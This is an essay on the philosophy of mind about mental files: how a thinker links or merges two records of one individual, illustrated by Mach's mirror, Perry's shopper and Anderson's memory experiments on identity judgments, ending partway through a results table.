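# How Information About Someone Becomes Information About Oneself: Linking and Merging Mental Files

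## Knowing a fact about yourself without knowing it is about you

A person can know a fact about someone without realizing that it is about themselves. If they later realize this, they may draw different conclusions and act differently, even if they have learned nothing more about how that individual looks or behaves. One group of theories in the philosophy of mind compares the mind to a filing system and describes the realization as an operation that joins two records of the same individual.

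An often-used example comes from the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach. In a footnote to *The Analysis of Sensations*, Mach (1914) describes climbing into an omnibus after a trying night on the train, just as another man appeared at the far end. He thought the man looked like a "shabby pedagogue", or schoolmaster, but he was seeing himself in a large mirror. In his youth, he had also taken a strong dislike to a face he saw in profile on the street, then found that it was his own, reflected by two angled mirrors at a shop. Mach concluded that people know their own looks poorly, and that he knew the typical look of his profession better than his own.

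The analysis that made the story useful to philosophers is the work of John Perry. Perry (1998), in *The Self*, splits the episode into three thoughts:

1. That man is a shabby pedagogue.
2. I am that man.
3. I am a shabby pedagogue.

The first thought is true and is about Mach, but it is not yet self-knowledge, which requires more than the knower and the known being the same person. The second thought, "I am that man", is an identity judgment. It adds no information about anyone's clothes, but Mach needs it to infer the third thought, that he himself is shabby. He is right about who is shabby only if the identity judgment is true. If he had been looking through a window at a shabby stranger, he would have been wrong to conclude that he himself was shabby.

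The word "I" in the last thought is hard to replace. Mach could have read "Mach is a shabby pedagogue" in the newspaper while he had amnesia and did not know that he was Mach. Perry thinks any other name or description would fail in the same way.

Mach's footnote does not mention what he did next, so to show how the last thought affects behavior, philosophers turn to a story in Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. Perry recalls pushing his cart round and round a tall supermarket counter, following a trail of sugar to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap. Finally Perry realized that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped and rearranged the sack. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that belief kept him walking until he came to believe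 "I am making a mess".

In a variant, Perry puts mirrors at both ends of the counter. He sees a reflection of a reflection of himself, takes it for the culprit in the other aisle, points, and says "he is making a mess". This belief is also true and about Perry, but it would make him speed up. Putting his name into the belief doesn't help either. "John Perry is making a mess" can explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", and "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain it just as well for a man who believed "I am de Gaulle".

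Perry concludes that what someone believes is distinct from the state they are in when they believe it. Another customer who sees sugar leaking from Perry's cart believes what Perry comes to believe, that Perry is making a mess, but has no reason to check their own sack. Considerate shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state and can be expected to look into their carts, though each has a belief about a different person.

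These anecdotes and thought experiments persuade because nearly everyone makes the same prediction about the man with the cart, but what the prediction proves is open to dispute. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017), point out that the same pattern occurs where "I" plays no special part. If I am at the airport to meet Jones, I will signal to a man only if I believe that he is Jones. On their view, the shopper's case shows no deep tie between first-person thought and action. They seem right that the story alone does not establish one, and Perry himself rejects the strongest reading of it. In *On Knowing Who I Am*, Perry (2023) denies having claimed that thought and action depend on some mental counterpart of the word "I". But the objection does not show that the identity judgment is unnecessary, since the person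 at the airport needs one too. If the case of "I" is special, the reason must be the kind of record a thinker keeps under "I".

### Mental files

A mental file is a mental record that stands for one individual and collects what the thinker takes to be true of it. Philosophers have talked about mental files for about fifty years, as Goodman recounts in *Mental Files* (2024). In an early version from 1974, P. F. Strawson pictured a man as a machine that keeps a card for each thing he can identify. When new information about one of these things arrives, the machine takes out the card for that thing, adds the information and puts the card back.

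Who a mental file is about depends on where its information comes from, even when that information is wrong. Mach's file on the man at the end of the bus is about Mach, because Mach is the man he sees, although he thinks the man is a stranger.

Files matter here because they keep information apart. François Recanati, in *Mental Files and Identity*, gives the example of a person who knows that Cicero was bald and that Tully was well-read, but has never learned that these are two names for one Roman. That person cannot conclude that some bald man was well-read, because the two facts sit in different files. Mach on the bus is in the same position:

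| | File on the man at the far end | File Mach uses for "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Where the contents come from | Sight of a figure across the bus | Bodily feeling, memory of the journey |
| Contents before he notices the mirror | Shabby; a pedagogue; has just got on | Tired; spent the night on a train; has just got on |
| What "I am that man" makes available | Tired; spent the night on a train | Shabby; a pedagogue |

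Before he notices the mirror, Mach can conclude that someone who has just got on is tired, since both facts are in one file. He cannot conclude that anyone is both tired and shabby, because those facts are in separate files. "Has just got on" appears in both columns, which might suggest that the files are about the same person, but two passengers can board a bus at the same moment.

When a thinker combines two facts from one file in this way, philosophers call it trading on identity. The thinker treats the facts as being about one thing without using a premise that they are. Goodman, drawing on work by John Campbell, explains why storing every identity as another belief, without files, would not be enough. Suppose Mach's mind were a list of sentences: "a is tired", "b is shabby", "a is b". The conclusion that someone is both tired and shabby follows only if the "a" in the first sentence and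 the "a" in the last stand for the same man. Adding a sentence to state this would introduce another "a" and raise the same question. At some point a mind has to treat two pieces of information as being about one individual without relying on a further sentence to link them. File theorists say that keeping them in one file amounts to doing this.

Philosophers disagree about how literally to take the word "file". Recanati thinks of files as real mental particulars, something like containers. Goodman and Gray think a mind can do the filing, sorting its representations by which ones concern the same thing, without having any containers in it. Strawson also offered a picture without cards, a sort of railway map on which each individual is a dot and lines connect the dot to what the thinker believes about it. The choice matters little for most purposes here, because on every version some pieces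 of information are ready to be combined and others are not, and accepting an identity changes which ones are ready.

### What makes a file the SELF file

More than one of a person's mental files may stand for that person. In *Perry on Self-Knowledge*, Neil Van Leeuwen (2012) gives the example of Jean Valjean, the convict in *Les Misérables*. Valjean is in prison and hears an announcement that 24601 will go into solitary confinement. He has forgotten that this is his own number, so he thinks that 24601 is unfortunate and feels no dread. He has one file for 24601 and another that he uses for "I". Both stand for him, so the SELF file can't be defined as the one that stands for its owner. Defining it as the file he expresses with "I" picks out the right one, but doesn't explain why he uses "I" to express that file rather than the other.

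Perry's answer, which he gives for what he calls the self-notion, is to look at how information gets into the file and which actions it guides. Suppose Mach is still confused in the bus. To find out whether the shabby pedagogue had lint on his vest, he would have to walk over and look, but he could check his own vest by lowering his head. He would then have no doubt about whose vest it was, and he could remove any lint by brushing his hand down his front, a movement people use to clean only their own vests.

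A first-person channel is a way of getting information that normally informs a thinker only about itself. Examples are lowering your head to look at your own front, feeling hungry, and sensing where your limbs are. The definition says "normally" because philosophers can imagine exceptions, such as Perry's mad scientist in a cinema who cross-connects the nerves of two people's stomachs, so that the more one of them eats, the fuller the other feels. Similarly, some movements normally affect the one who makes them, such as scratching or lifting a cup to the lips. The SELF file is the file that takes in information from first-person channels and that a thinker uses directly to guide such movements.

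Van Leeuwen applies this test to Valjean's two files. When Valjean sees a fence in front of him or has a toothache, that information goes into one file and leaves the 24601 file unchanged. A kindly wish that 24601 should eat well does not cause Valjean to lift food to his own mouth. His SELF file is the one that receives the information about the fence and the toothache, and whose role in his desires leads him to move his own hand to his own lips. The definition is not circular, because the test does not mention "I" and one can describe the channels and movements before looking for the file that connects them.

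It also explains how Mach's belief about the lint differs from his belief that he is shabby. The second belief depends on picking out a man and judging that the man is himself, and that judgment might be false. Philosophers call beliefs that depend on such a judgment identification-dependent. When Mach looks down and sees lint on himself, he doesn't need to make that judgment. Both beliefs can end up in his SELF file, where they may look alike.

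### Buffers, names and descriptions

Mach's file on the man at the far end is a perceptual buffer, a temporary file for something the thinker currently perceives, and it lasts as long as the perception does. Perry uses the word "here" to show why a thinker shouldn't keep adding to such a file once its object has gone. On Tuesday he is in Tokyo and thinks, truly, that Japanese is the official language here. On Friday, back in Palo Alto, he thinks, again truly, that Senator Stanford used to live near here. If he combined both thoughts in one "here" file, it would describe a place that does not exist. "That man" has the same problem, since it picks out a different man from one moment to the next. But a person is only ever identical with one person, so information can accumulate under "I" for a lifetime. This makes the SELF file an odd hybrid, as closely tied to perception and movement as any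 buffer, but permanent.

For everything else worth remembering, people need files that do not depend on what is in front of them at the moment, and they keep these under names, numbers or descriptions. Such a file can grow for years through reading and hearsay, yet its owner may be unable to use it when it would help. Someone who knows that Kansas City is a good place for a steak dinner cannot apply that knowledge if they are there without realizing it. Perry also gives an example about himself. A university library posts a list of its worst borrowers by card number, and he marvels at how often the holder of one card has returned books late, not realizing that the card is his.

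Perry began his search in the supermarket with only a description, "the shopper with the torn sack". He had seen the spilled sugar but not the man he was after. Not every description calls for a file. You can believe that whoever gets the most votes will win the next election without having anyone in mind or trying to keep track of anyone. But a shopper looking for a culprit is trying to keep track of one particular person and learn more about him, which is what file theorists think files are for. In the version with mirrors, the shopper also has a perceptual buffer. He can have both a description file and a buffer on himself and still keep searching, because he doesn't realize that they are about him.

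All these cases, along with that of a soldier with amnesia who reads his own name on a list, raise the question of what operation joins a file of this sort to the SELF file. The answer has to cover names and descriptions as well as reflections, which some animals also seem to connect with themselves in mirror experiments. It also has to specify whether both files survive (linking) or one file replaces them (merging).

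Joining differs from mere association, which is a learned tendency of one representation to call up another. Suppose Mach had never noticed the mirror, and the man at the far end had simply reminded him of himself. Seeing the man would have brought his own appearance to mind, and might even have made him glance down at his vest, as someone who had understood the mirror might do. But he would have had no reason to conclude that he was shabby, or to infer from lint on the other man's vest that there was lint on his own.

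## What accepting an identity does to two files

Take again the person who knows that Cicero was bald and that Tully was well-read, and imagine her as a student of Roman history. With the facts in separate files, she can't conclude that anyone was both. Then a teacher tells her that Cicero is Tully. She has learned nothing more about his hair or his education, but a new argument is open to her:

1. Cicero was bald.
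2. Tully was well-read.
3. Cicero is Tully.
4. So someone was both bald and well-read.

Recanati borrows Perry's word "linking" for the operation behind the third line. When a thinker links two files, information can pass between them, and she can use facts from both in one inference. On this account, to accept the identity is to link the files. If the student said she accepted that Cicero was Tully but had no idea whether any bald man had been well-read, we would doubt that she had accepted it. Recanati thinks the same operation occurs in recognition, when a thinker links a file on something she sees to a file from memory.

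Linking affects plans as well as conclusions. Clarke (2022), in *Mental Filing Systems*, describes Pierre, who is in Paris and wants to visit Londres. At the Gare du Nord he sees a train for London but doesn't realize that it is the same city. He connects his wish with one name and the train with the other, so he has no reason to go to the platform. When a stranger tells him that Londres is London, he decides to go.

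### Two facts in one file

Suppose the student had heard both facts under one name:

1. Cicero was bald.
2. Cicero was well-read.
3. So someone was both bald and well-read.

This argument has no identity premise, not even an unstated one like "Cicero is Cicero" that people leave out because it is too obvious to mention. If it had one, reasoning inside one file would be a hidden version of reasoning across two. John Campbell's regress argument, which came up earlier as a reason for positing files, shows why this can't be right. The unstated premise would contain two more uses of "Cicero", and the student would need a further premise to connect each of them with a use in the original argument. Each further premise would need two more in the same way, so she would never reach the conclusion.

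Instead, she relies on what Recanati calls a presumption of identity, as opposed to a judgment of identity, which joins two files. He quotes Laura Schroeter's version of the argument, which is that if every sameness had to be established by a judgment, even inferring P from P would require infinitely many judgments.

The regress also shows that the one identity judgment in the student's original argument, "Cicero is Tully", relies on two presumptions of identity. It helps her only because she takes "Cicero" in that line to refer to the man in line 1 and "Tully" to refer to the man in line 2, and she has no premises for either. Links therefore depend on files, or on something with the same function, although a file can work without links.

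Mistaken judgments and mistaken presumptions of identity also have to be corrected differently. If the student was wrong to accept that Cicero is Tully, she can withdraw that one belief. But if she has mixed up two Romans in a single file, she has no such belief to withdraw and must check the facts in the file one by one. The same difference applies to thoughts about oneself. Mach can withdraw the judgment "I am that man", but when he thinks that he is both tired and hungry, he doesn't rely on any identity judgment that he could withdraw.

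The regress argument establishes that a mind must have some way of marking sameness without stating it, but not that minds contain files, since there may be many ways to do that. Ruth Millikan's *Images of Identity* (1997) lists several candidates, including a single shared record, duplicates of one symbol, and synchrony between representations.

### Merging and linking

The first file theorists held instead that the student merges two files when she hears that Cicero is Tully. As Goodman recounts, Michael Lockwood proposed in 1971 that names indicate particular files to a hearer. A speaker who says "Cicero is Tully" assumes that the hearer has two files on one man and instructs her to merge them. Strawson described the same change three years later with his cards. The machine takes out both cards, prepares a new one with both names and all the information, puts it into stock, and throws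 the old ones away.

Lockwood and Strawson wanted to explain how a true identity statement can inform anyone, since it seems to mean only that a thing is itself. On Strawson's account, the student combines two cards into one without adding a fact to her stock. She ends up with fewer entries, because anything written on both old cards now appears once.

Merging gives the right result for the inference, because with everything on one card, the student can conclude that someone was both bald and well-read without using an identity premise. The objections to merging concern what it destroys.

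One of them is about confidence, and Recanati takes it from Millikan and Krista Lawlor. Suppose the student found the identity in a footnote that she only half trusts. If she merges the files and the footnote is wrong, she has a single file that mentions both baldness and learning, with no record of which man had which. If she links them, she still has both files and can drop the link. Recanati concludes that merging is one way to deal with an identity and should not be automatic. Perry also allows that the files may stay separate while an identification is tentative.

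Recanati says that a link can easily be undone. That is true of the link itself, but the beliefs the student formed by using it may be harder to undo. She may have copied "well-read" into her Cicero file, or concluded from this one man that bald people make good scholars. Dropping the link won't remove those beliefs unless she remembers which of them depended on it.

Recanati gives more weight to another objection, that the merging account treats a second file on the same thing as a defect to be repaired. If you see a man cutting his grass and recognize him as Noam Chomsky, you have a perceptual buffer, which keeps filling up with information about what he is doing, and a file on Chomsky that you built up by reading. You link them, but there is no reason for either to disappear. For Recanati, files are modes of presentation, or ways of thinking of a thing, and someone can think of one thing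 in several ways at once while knowing that it is one thing.

Millikan also sees a conflict here, and calls the effects of Strawson's model on the idea of modes of presentation in thought "devastating". The conflict leaves open whether to give up the model or modes of presentation. Recanati keeps modes of presentation and rejects merging as a general account.

How much this objection proves depends on whether each source of information needs its own file. Recanati thinks it does, because if all the facts in a file come through one relation to one object, the thinker is usually right to combine them without checking. But as Goodman points out, people often combine what they see with what others have told them, apparently without any identity premise. Prosser (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Mental Files*, argues that one file can persist while its sources change, and sees no use for a separate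 file for each source. On that view, you might have only one Chomsky file, which now has a new source.

The need for separate files is clearer in Mach's case. Suppose he merges his buffer on the man at the far end with his SELF file, so that whatever he sees there enters the SELF file. If another passenger steps in front of the mirror, Mach will come to believe that he is wearing that passenger's hat. If merging instead moves only the buffer's contents into the SELF file and leaves the view of the far end outside, Mach will need a new identity judgment for everything else he notices in the mirror. A link avoids both problems because he can keep it while the mirror shows him and drop it afterwards. Mach correctly judged that he was that man and had no doubts about it, so this reason for keeping two files does not depend on his being unsure.

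Perry's own view is somewhere in between. He says the more permanent file absorbs the buffer once the thinker recognizes the object. Recanati thinks the buffer should last as long as the perception. When you walk on and lose sight of the man with the mower, the buffer disappears and its contents pass to the Chomsky file. Both accounts end with one file, so they differ only about the period when you have recognized the man but are still watching him. During that period you can still wonder whether that man really is Chomsky, which requires a way of thinking of him that doesn't use the Chomsky file. This seems a good reason to prefer Recanati's timing.

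Recanati keeps merging for one type of file, which he calls an encyclopedia entry. His example is a file on Mont Blanc that takes in information about the mountain however it arrives. Such a file needs some source, but no particular one. Two entries on Mont Blanc would draw on exactly the same sources, so someone could have both only by mistakenly thinking there were two mountains. Strawson was writing about proper names, which people associate with entries of this kind. On Recanati's reading, Strawson described a real operation, but it doesn't apply to files in general.

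"Cicero" and "Tully" are names too, so by Recanati's own rule the student should merge her two files once she is sure of the identity. But Mach should never merge his buffer with his SELF file, even when he is sure of the identity.

### Does filing already presuppose identity?

Two of Recanati's doctoral students, Michael Murez and Gregory Bochner, objected that his account is circular. It explains identity judgments as links between files, and a file holds whatever the thinker takes to concern one object. But taking two facts to concern one object looks very much like judging that they do, which is the kind of judgment the account was supposed to explain. Bochner also concluded that if the mind has to decide that there is one object before it opens one file, then such decisions explain why Cicero and Tully seem to the student to be two people, and the files only record them.

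Recanati replies by starting with something more basic, which he calls proto-files. A proto-file accepts only information that arrives in one way. The proto-file THAT MAN*, for example, holds only what the observer gets by attending to the man with the mower, just as SELF* holds only what a thinker learns about itself from the inside. The visual system combines the man's shape and movements without the observer judging that they belong to one man. The way information arrives determines which proto-file it enters, so the thinker doesn't have to work out whom it concerns.

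A proto-file is too limited to serve as a concept. The observer can't put "is a linguist" into THAT MAN*, because looking at a man with a mower doesn't show that he is a linguist. To become a full file, a proto-file must be able to take in information from other sources. Recanati calls the operation that makes this possible "proto-linking". Identity judgments are involved only at the next level, where a thinker links existing full files.

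This removes the circle, because proto-files don't depend on identity judgments and proto-linking isn't an identity judgment. But it doesn't explain why a mind proto-links these two proto-files and not some other pair. The reason can't be that the thinker judges them to be about the same thing. Recanati suggests that if animals without concepts can recognize things, they do so by proto-linking. Their recognition could well start as a learned response to familiar cues, which is also how an association starts. In that case, proto-linking would have to differ from association in what the animal can do with the information afterwards.

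### Filing without files

Those who disagree about merging assume that the student has two files to merge or link. Goodman and Gray, in *Mental Filing* (2022), think that files are a useful metaphor but that the theory works better without them. One of their reasons is that if files are containers, it is unclear whether the belief that Caesar loved Brutus goes in the Caesar file, the Brutus file or both. Desires are also hard to place in files. A person who believes that Hesperus, the evening star, is visible and who wants to see Hesperus will look up at the sky. She trades on identity between a belief and a desire, but file theorists usually say that putting something in a file amounts to believing it.

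Goodman and Gray replace files with a relation between representations, which they call coordination. If two of a thinker's representations are coordinated, she is entitled to trade on identity between them. In *Mental Filing, Continued…* (2024), they compare two people who both believe that George Eliot was an author and that she was from Nuneaton. The first would use the name "George Eliot" to express both beliefs. The second would use "George Eliot" for one belief and "Mary Ann Evans" for the other. Only the first is entitled to conclude that some author was from Nuneaton, because only her beliefs are coordinated.

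They add that coordination can't be found by examining the beliefs one at a time, and they compare it to chess. You could fully describe how Smith is playing without mentioning Jones, and how Jones is playing without mentioning Smith, and still not have said that they are playing each other.

Goodman and Gray say that two representations of an object are coordinated only if the thinker is disposed to trade on identity between them. The thinker must also have a way of getting information about the object, and would have to treat anything new learned that way as being about the same thing as both representations. This second requirement is meant to rule out a creature that sorts incoming information at random. Such a creature might combine facts as readily as we do, but it would be right only by luck, and Goodman and Gray don't think it would be entitled to its conclusions.

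Clarke objects that this leaves out what causes the disposition to combine facts, and uses "file" for whatever causes it. A file is an item in the mind with a changing collection of properties attached to it. Because the properties are attached to the same item, the thinker will say yes when asked whether anything has all of them. Clarke argues that anyone who denies there are such items has to say either that people don't have the disposition or that nothing causes it. A property can be attached to a file as something desired or feared as well as something believed, so Clarke's account can include the wish to see Hesperus.

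Clarke also disagrees about what entitles a thinker to trade on identity. Clarke holds that the thinker has to watch for conflicts among the results and resolve them by dropping some beliefs or, at worst, by abandoning a file and sorting its contents again. Once a thinker has files and monitors them in this way, Clarke thinks there is nothing left for coordination to explain. Even the creature that sorts at random might be entitled to a few of its conclusions if it monitored them well enough.

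In their 2024 paper, Goodman and Gray reply that they never denied that there are mental representations of objects, only that these have the structure of a file. They complain that Clarke sometimes counts any organization that does the filing as a file, and that when Clarke does describe a file as a collection of properties, the explanation doesn't depend on that structure. If the mind stored "Caesar loved Brutus" twice, once in each file, some interventions might destroy one copy and spare the other, and they say this sort of evidence would help.

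I think both sides are partly right, which would be compatible with either theory. Clarke says so little about files that the word "file" adds little to "whatever causes the disposition". But something does cause the disposition, and anyone looking for a link inside a working mind would have to look for that cause.

Linking is Recanati's term, but the other two views also have room for the operation:

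| | What keeps the two bodies of information apart | What a link would be | What merging would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recanati | They are in separate containers | A connection that lets information pass between the containers | One container replaces both |
| Goodman and Gray | Representations under "Cicero" are not coordinated with those under "Tully" | A belief that Cicero is Tully, with one side coordinated with the "Cicero" representations and the other with the "Tully" ones | All the representations become coordinated with one another |
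| Clarke | They are attached to separate items | A belief that Cicero is Tully, which the thinker can use as a premise | All the properties become attached to one item |

On all three views, after linking, the student's conclusion depends on an identity that she can later reject. If she stops believing that Cicero is Tully, she should give up the conclusion that someone was both bald and well-read, unless she has other grounds for it, but keep both beliefs she started from. After a merger, she has no such identity to reject. Researchers could therefore test for linking by looking for this pattern of revision, without first settling whether there are files. The views differ over whether she has to call up the identity each time she uses it, an extra step that might show up in reaction times.

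Murez, who had pressed the circularity objection, has since defended a rival to Goodman and Gray's view. In *Thought coordination as concept identity* (2026), he proposes that two thoughts are coordinated when the thinker uses the same concept again, where a concept is a physical item that researchers could in principle identify by other means. He concedes that the regress argument can't prove this, because it shows only that the mind's processes must respond to some relation between representations that the mind doesn't also explicitly represent. But he thinks a well-designed mind would probably use sameness of the representation itself, since its processes could certainly respond to that.

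He also cites a 2024 experiment by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, who found that pronouns reactivate the same neurons in the human hippocampus as the nouns they refer back to. Murez argues that his view predicts this, while Goodman and Gray's doesn't. The result favors him only modestly, because their view doesn't rule it out. The experiment also concerns people who already take the noun and the pronoun to stand for the same person. A closer test of linking and merging would record from such neurons before and after someone learned that two names belonged to the same person.

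### Files that fuse and split

Merging raises a puzzle about which file survives. After the student merges her files, she needs no identity premise to go from yesterday's thought that Cicero was bald to today's thought that he was bald. The same is true of yesterday's thought that Tully was well-read. If two thoughts belong to the same file because she can trade on identity between them, then the merged file is identical with both the old Cicero file and the old Tully file. But those were two different files, and two different things can't both be identical with a third.

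Prosser compares this with puzzles about personal identity in which one person splits into two, and borrows a solution from them. On this account, a file is a series of momentary file-stages. Saying that two stages belong to "the same file" is a convenient shorthand for saying that the thinker can trade on identity between them. Unlike identity, this relation can connect one stage to several others without connecting those others to each other. The old Cicero stage and the old Tully stage both continue into the merged stage, but it doesn't follow that they belonged to one file.

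Splitting a file is harder than fusing two. Prosser imagines someone who becomes convinced that London is two cities, one the capital of the United Kingdom and the other its most populous city. She sorts her old beliefs into two new files. Neither file receives everything, so she can't simply carry on from her old thoughts, and Prosser sees no clear case for saying that her old way of thinking of London has survived. The student would also have to sort her beliefs into two files if she merged her files and then discovered that Cicero was not Tully.

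Prosser also says that two files should not normally contradict each other when they merge, since it would have been irrational to identify Hesperus with Phosphorus while believing that only one of them had some property. Mach on the bus is an exception. His file on the man records that the man got on at the far end, and his SELF file records that he himself got on at the near end. He can still rationally accept "I am that man", because the mirror explains the discrepancy. But he then has to reject one of the two entries, so accepting an identity can't just be a matter of pooling the two files' contents.

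There may also be a compromise between merging and linking. Recanati discusses an example from Ángel Pinillos in which astronomers debate whether to investigate both Hesperus and Phosphorus, get evidence that they are identical, and immediately send probes "there". Anyone who understands the report knows that "there" stands for the same thing as each name, although the astronomers needed evidence that the two names stood for the same thing. Recanati suggests that a thinker who learns the identity can open a third file for the planet and keep the original two inside it, linked. The third file is like Strawson's new card, except that the thinker keeps the old ones. Goodman and Gray can describe the example without a third file, by saying that "there" is coordinated with each name while the names are not coordinated with each other.

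Trading on identity might also work in only one direction. García-Carpintero (2025), in *Coordination*, holds that coordination isn't always symmetric, since a pronoun depends on the name it refers back to but not vice versa. Prosser imagines a person who goes straight from "a is F" to "b is F" but needs a further premise to go from "b is F" to "a is F". If the student were like this, she would conclude that Tully was bald as soon as she heard that Cicero was, but would conclude nothing about Cicero from hearing that Tully was well-read. Prosser thinks something would be wrong with such a person's rationality, but sees no reason why she couldn't exist. A teacher who tested her only with facts about Cicero would think she had accepted the identity.

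## How human memory joins two records of one person

If a thinker has to call up an identity each time she uses it, the extra step should take time. The psychologists John Anderson and Reid Hastie looked for such a delay in 1974, in an experiment that Anderson (1977), in *Memory for information about individuals*, describes and extends. Participants memorized sentences like these:

- James Bartlett rescued the kitten.
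- James Bartlett adopted the child.
- The lawyer caused the accident.
- The lawyer cursed the salesgirl.

They also learned, either before or after these sentences, that James Bartlett is the lawyer. Then they judged whether test sentences were true. Some test sentences repeated ones they had studied word for word. Others, such as "James Bartlett caused the accident", were inferences that depended on Bartlett being the lawyer.

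Participants who learned first that the sentences were about one person accepted inferences roughly as quickly as studied sentences. Those who learned this last took almost twice as long on inferences about "the lawyer" as on studied sentences about him.

### What the delay measures

Anderson treats memory as a network in which each individual has a node. Facts about the individual attach to this node, so it serves as a mental file. When someone reads a test sentence, activation spreads through the network from the concepts in the sentence, and the reader answers "true" once it has reached everything the answer depends on. This takes longer if activation has more to reach or if irrelevant connections draw some of it away.

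Someone who already knows that Bartlett is the lawyer can attach all four facts to one node, so it makes no difference which label a question uses. Someone who learns the identity last has already set up two nodes. To confirm that the lawyer adopted the child, this person needs three pieces of information: that the man at one node adopted the child, that he is the same man as the one at the other node, and that the man at the other node is the lawyer. Confirming a studied sentence requires only one of the nodes. If people take longer to confirm inferences than studied sentences, this is therefore a sign that they have two linked nodes.

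In the 1977 experiments, each participant learned some identities early and others late:

1. Participants learned which of four names went with which of four professions. They typed one when they saw the other, until they got every pair right five times in a row.
2. They read two facts about each name and each profession, including four names and four professions that they had not yet paired. Anderson didn't tell them that this was a memory task. He asked them to make up a continuation for each sentence, and to imagine that everyone lived in one small town.
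3. They took a timed test on the studied sentences, mixed with false ones that put a fact with the wrong person. They restudied any true sentence they got wrong.
4. They learned the other four identities, which concerned people they already had facts about.
5. They took a second timed test, which now included inferences. After each answer, the screen told them whether they were right.
6. They wrote down the two facts they had originally learned with each label.

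The clearest results come from the third experiment, which replaced names with labels like "the smart Russian" and "the tall lawyer". Anderson, in *The Processing of Referring Expressions within a Semantic Network* (1978), gives the average response times in the first block of the second test, in milliseconds:

| | Studied sentence | Inference | Extra time for the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity learned first | 2310 | 2388 | 78 |
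| Identity learned last | 1978 | 2634 | 656 |

The 656-millisecond delay can't be explained by the fact that people may be quicker to accept a sentence they have seen before. The inferences were just as new to participants when they had learned the identity first, yet the delay was then only 78 milliseconds. Participants also confirmed the studied sentences faster when they had learned the identity last. This fits the theory, because each node would then hold two facts instead of four, leaving fewer facts to interfere.

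Learning identities also seems to have made participants slower to reject false sentences. In the first experiment, they took 321 milliseconds longer to do so at the start of the second test than in the first test, although they had become slightly faster at accepting studied sentences. Anderson's explanation is that they now had to check whether a sentence followed from an identity before rejecting it.

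### From a link to a single record

The third experiment repeated the second test four times, and the delay for late identities shrank with each block. Anderson describes the delay as disappearing by the end, but in his fuller report from 1977 it averaged 356 milliseconds over the four blocks and seemed to level off above zero. He suggests that participants sometimes remembered the exact wording of a studied sentence, which would always give studied sentences a small advantage.

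To explain the decline, Anderson proposes that participants start with a link and gradually move toward a merger. When they learn that the smart Russian is the tall lawyer, they store the fact that the two nodes stand for the same man. Anderson assumes that people cannot erase anything from memory, so they can't combine the nodes immediately as Strawson's machine did, by throwing its old cards away.

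Participants then copy facts from one node to the other, one at a time, as test questions bring them to mind. They can't do this earlier because people can copy only what is active in working memory, and they aren't thinking about these facts while they learn that both nodes represent the same person. After enough questions, one node has all the facts, and the connections to the other weaken from disuse.

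Linking and merging would then be two stages of one process, at least for people we know only from a few sentences. Anderson thinks a sensible memory should work this way. Suppose an acquaintance tells you about someone who gave him a bad time, and you later realize that this person is your best friend. You would do better to move the story into your record of your friend than to keep two records of one person. Philosophers who oppose automatic merging would reply that you might be wrong about who the person was.

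The shrinking delay is weaker evidence for this process than it looks. Every inference was repeated in every block, with feedback, so participants could have learned "the smart Russian caused the accident" as one more true sentence. This kind of learning is hard to distinguish from copying a fact. A better test would hold some facts back until the last block. Inferences from those facts should still be slow if people copy facts only when a question brings them up, but fast if they have merged the two records.

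The final recall task also counts against the claim that participants lose access to one node. Anderson counted how often they wrote a fact under the wrong label for the right person. In the third experiment, they did this 47 times for every 100 correct answers if they had learned the identity first, but only 8 times if they had learned it last. So in the latter case, they could still tell facts learned about the Russian from facts learned about the lawyer, even after four blocks of testing. Memory for exact wording is unlikely to explain the gap, since participants had read both kinds of sentence equally often.

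I think the results support a link followed by copying, but not a full merger. If Anderson had announced that the Russian wasn't the lawyer after all, most participants could probably have sorted the facts correctly. He didn't test this, so the experiments don't show what people do when they stop believing two people are the same.

Viewers of a film with a late twist also keep their earlier interpretation after learning the new one. In *Neural representations of naturalistic events are updated*, participants learned at the end of a film that a character they had taken for a doctor was a ghost. When they retold the scenes, most gave both interpretations, often in the form "Initially I thought that… but now I know that…". They were reinterpreting one character, though, rather than learning that two were the same person.

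### Names and descriptions

In the experiments with names, the delay occurred in only one direction. Anderson's first experiment shows this in the first block of its second test, for identities that participants had learned last. When a question was about "the lawyer", they took 2.01 seconds to confirm a fact they had learned about the lawyer and 2.63 seconds to confirm one they had learned about James Bartlett. When the question was about "James Bartlett", they took 2.62 seconds for a Bartlett fact and 2.59 seconds for a lawyer fact, so the inference took no extra time. Prosser's imaginary person, who could trade on identity in only one direction, is a more extreme case of this asymmetry.

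Anderson's explanation is that participants keep the node with more information on it. A bare name tells them little about the person, while "the lawyer" suggests a way of life. For the identities they learned last, they correctly judged 95% of studied sentences with professions and 78% of those with names. So when they learn that Bartlett is the lawyer, they attach the name to the lawyer's node straight away, and the name then leads to both nodes while "the lawyer" still leads to only one.

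The same numbers may have a simpler explanation, which is that participants were slow to retrieve facts they had learned badly. Any question that involved a name took about 2.6 seconds to answer, whether the name was in the question or participants had learned the fact under that name. The third experiment found no such asymmetry between nationalities and professions, as both explanations predict.

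One result supports Anderson's account. After the second set of identities, participants became 313 milliseconds slower to confirm studied sentences with names, but only 10 milliseconds slower to confirm those with professions. That is what should happen if the name had gained a second connection that drew activation away. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the first experiment, but Anderson found it again in the second.

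The second experiment also shows that someone can know an identity and fail to use it. In the first block, participants correctly accepted 99% of the identity statements they had learned last, but only 51% of the inferences that applied a fact about a name to a profession. Forgetting explains part of this, since they accepted only 69% of the studied sentences with those names. Still, Recanati's view that accepting an identity means linking two files has to allow for links that people have but do not always use.

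### When an early identity is not enough

Learning the identity first didn't guarantee a single node either. In the table, the extra time is for the first block of the second test. A mix-up is a fact that participants recalled under the person's other label.

| Experiment | Labels | Portraits? | Extra time for inferences, identity first | Mix-ups per 100 correct, identity first | Mix-ups per 100 correct, identity last |
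|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Hastie | Name and profession | Yes | Very little | 68 | 7 |
| Anderson's first | Name and profession | No | 680 ms | 52 | 34 |
| Anderson's second | Name and profession | Yes | 320 ms | 61 | 34 |
| Anderson's third | "Smart Russian" and "tall lawyer" | Yes | 78 ms | 47 | 8 |

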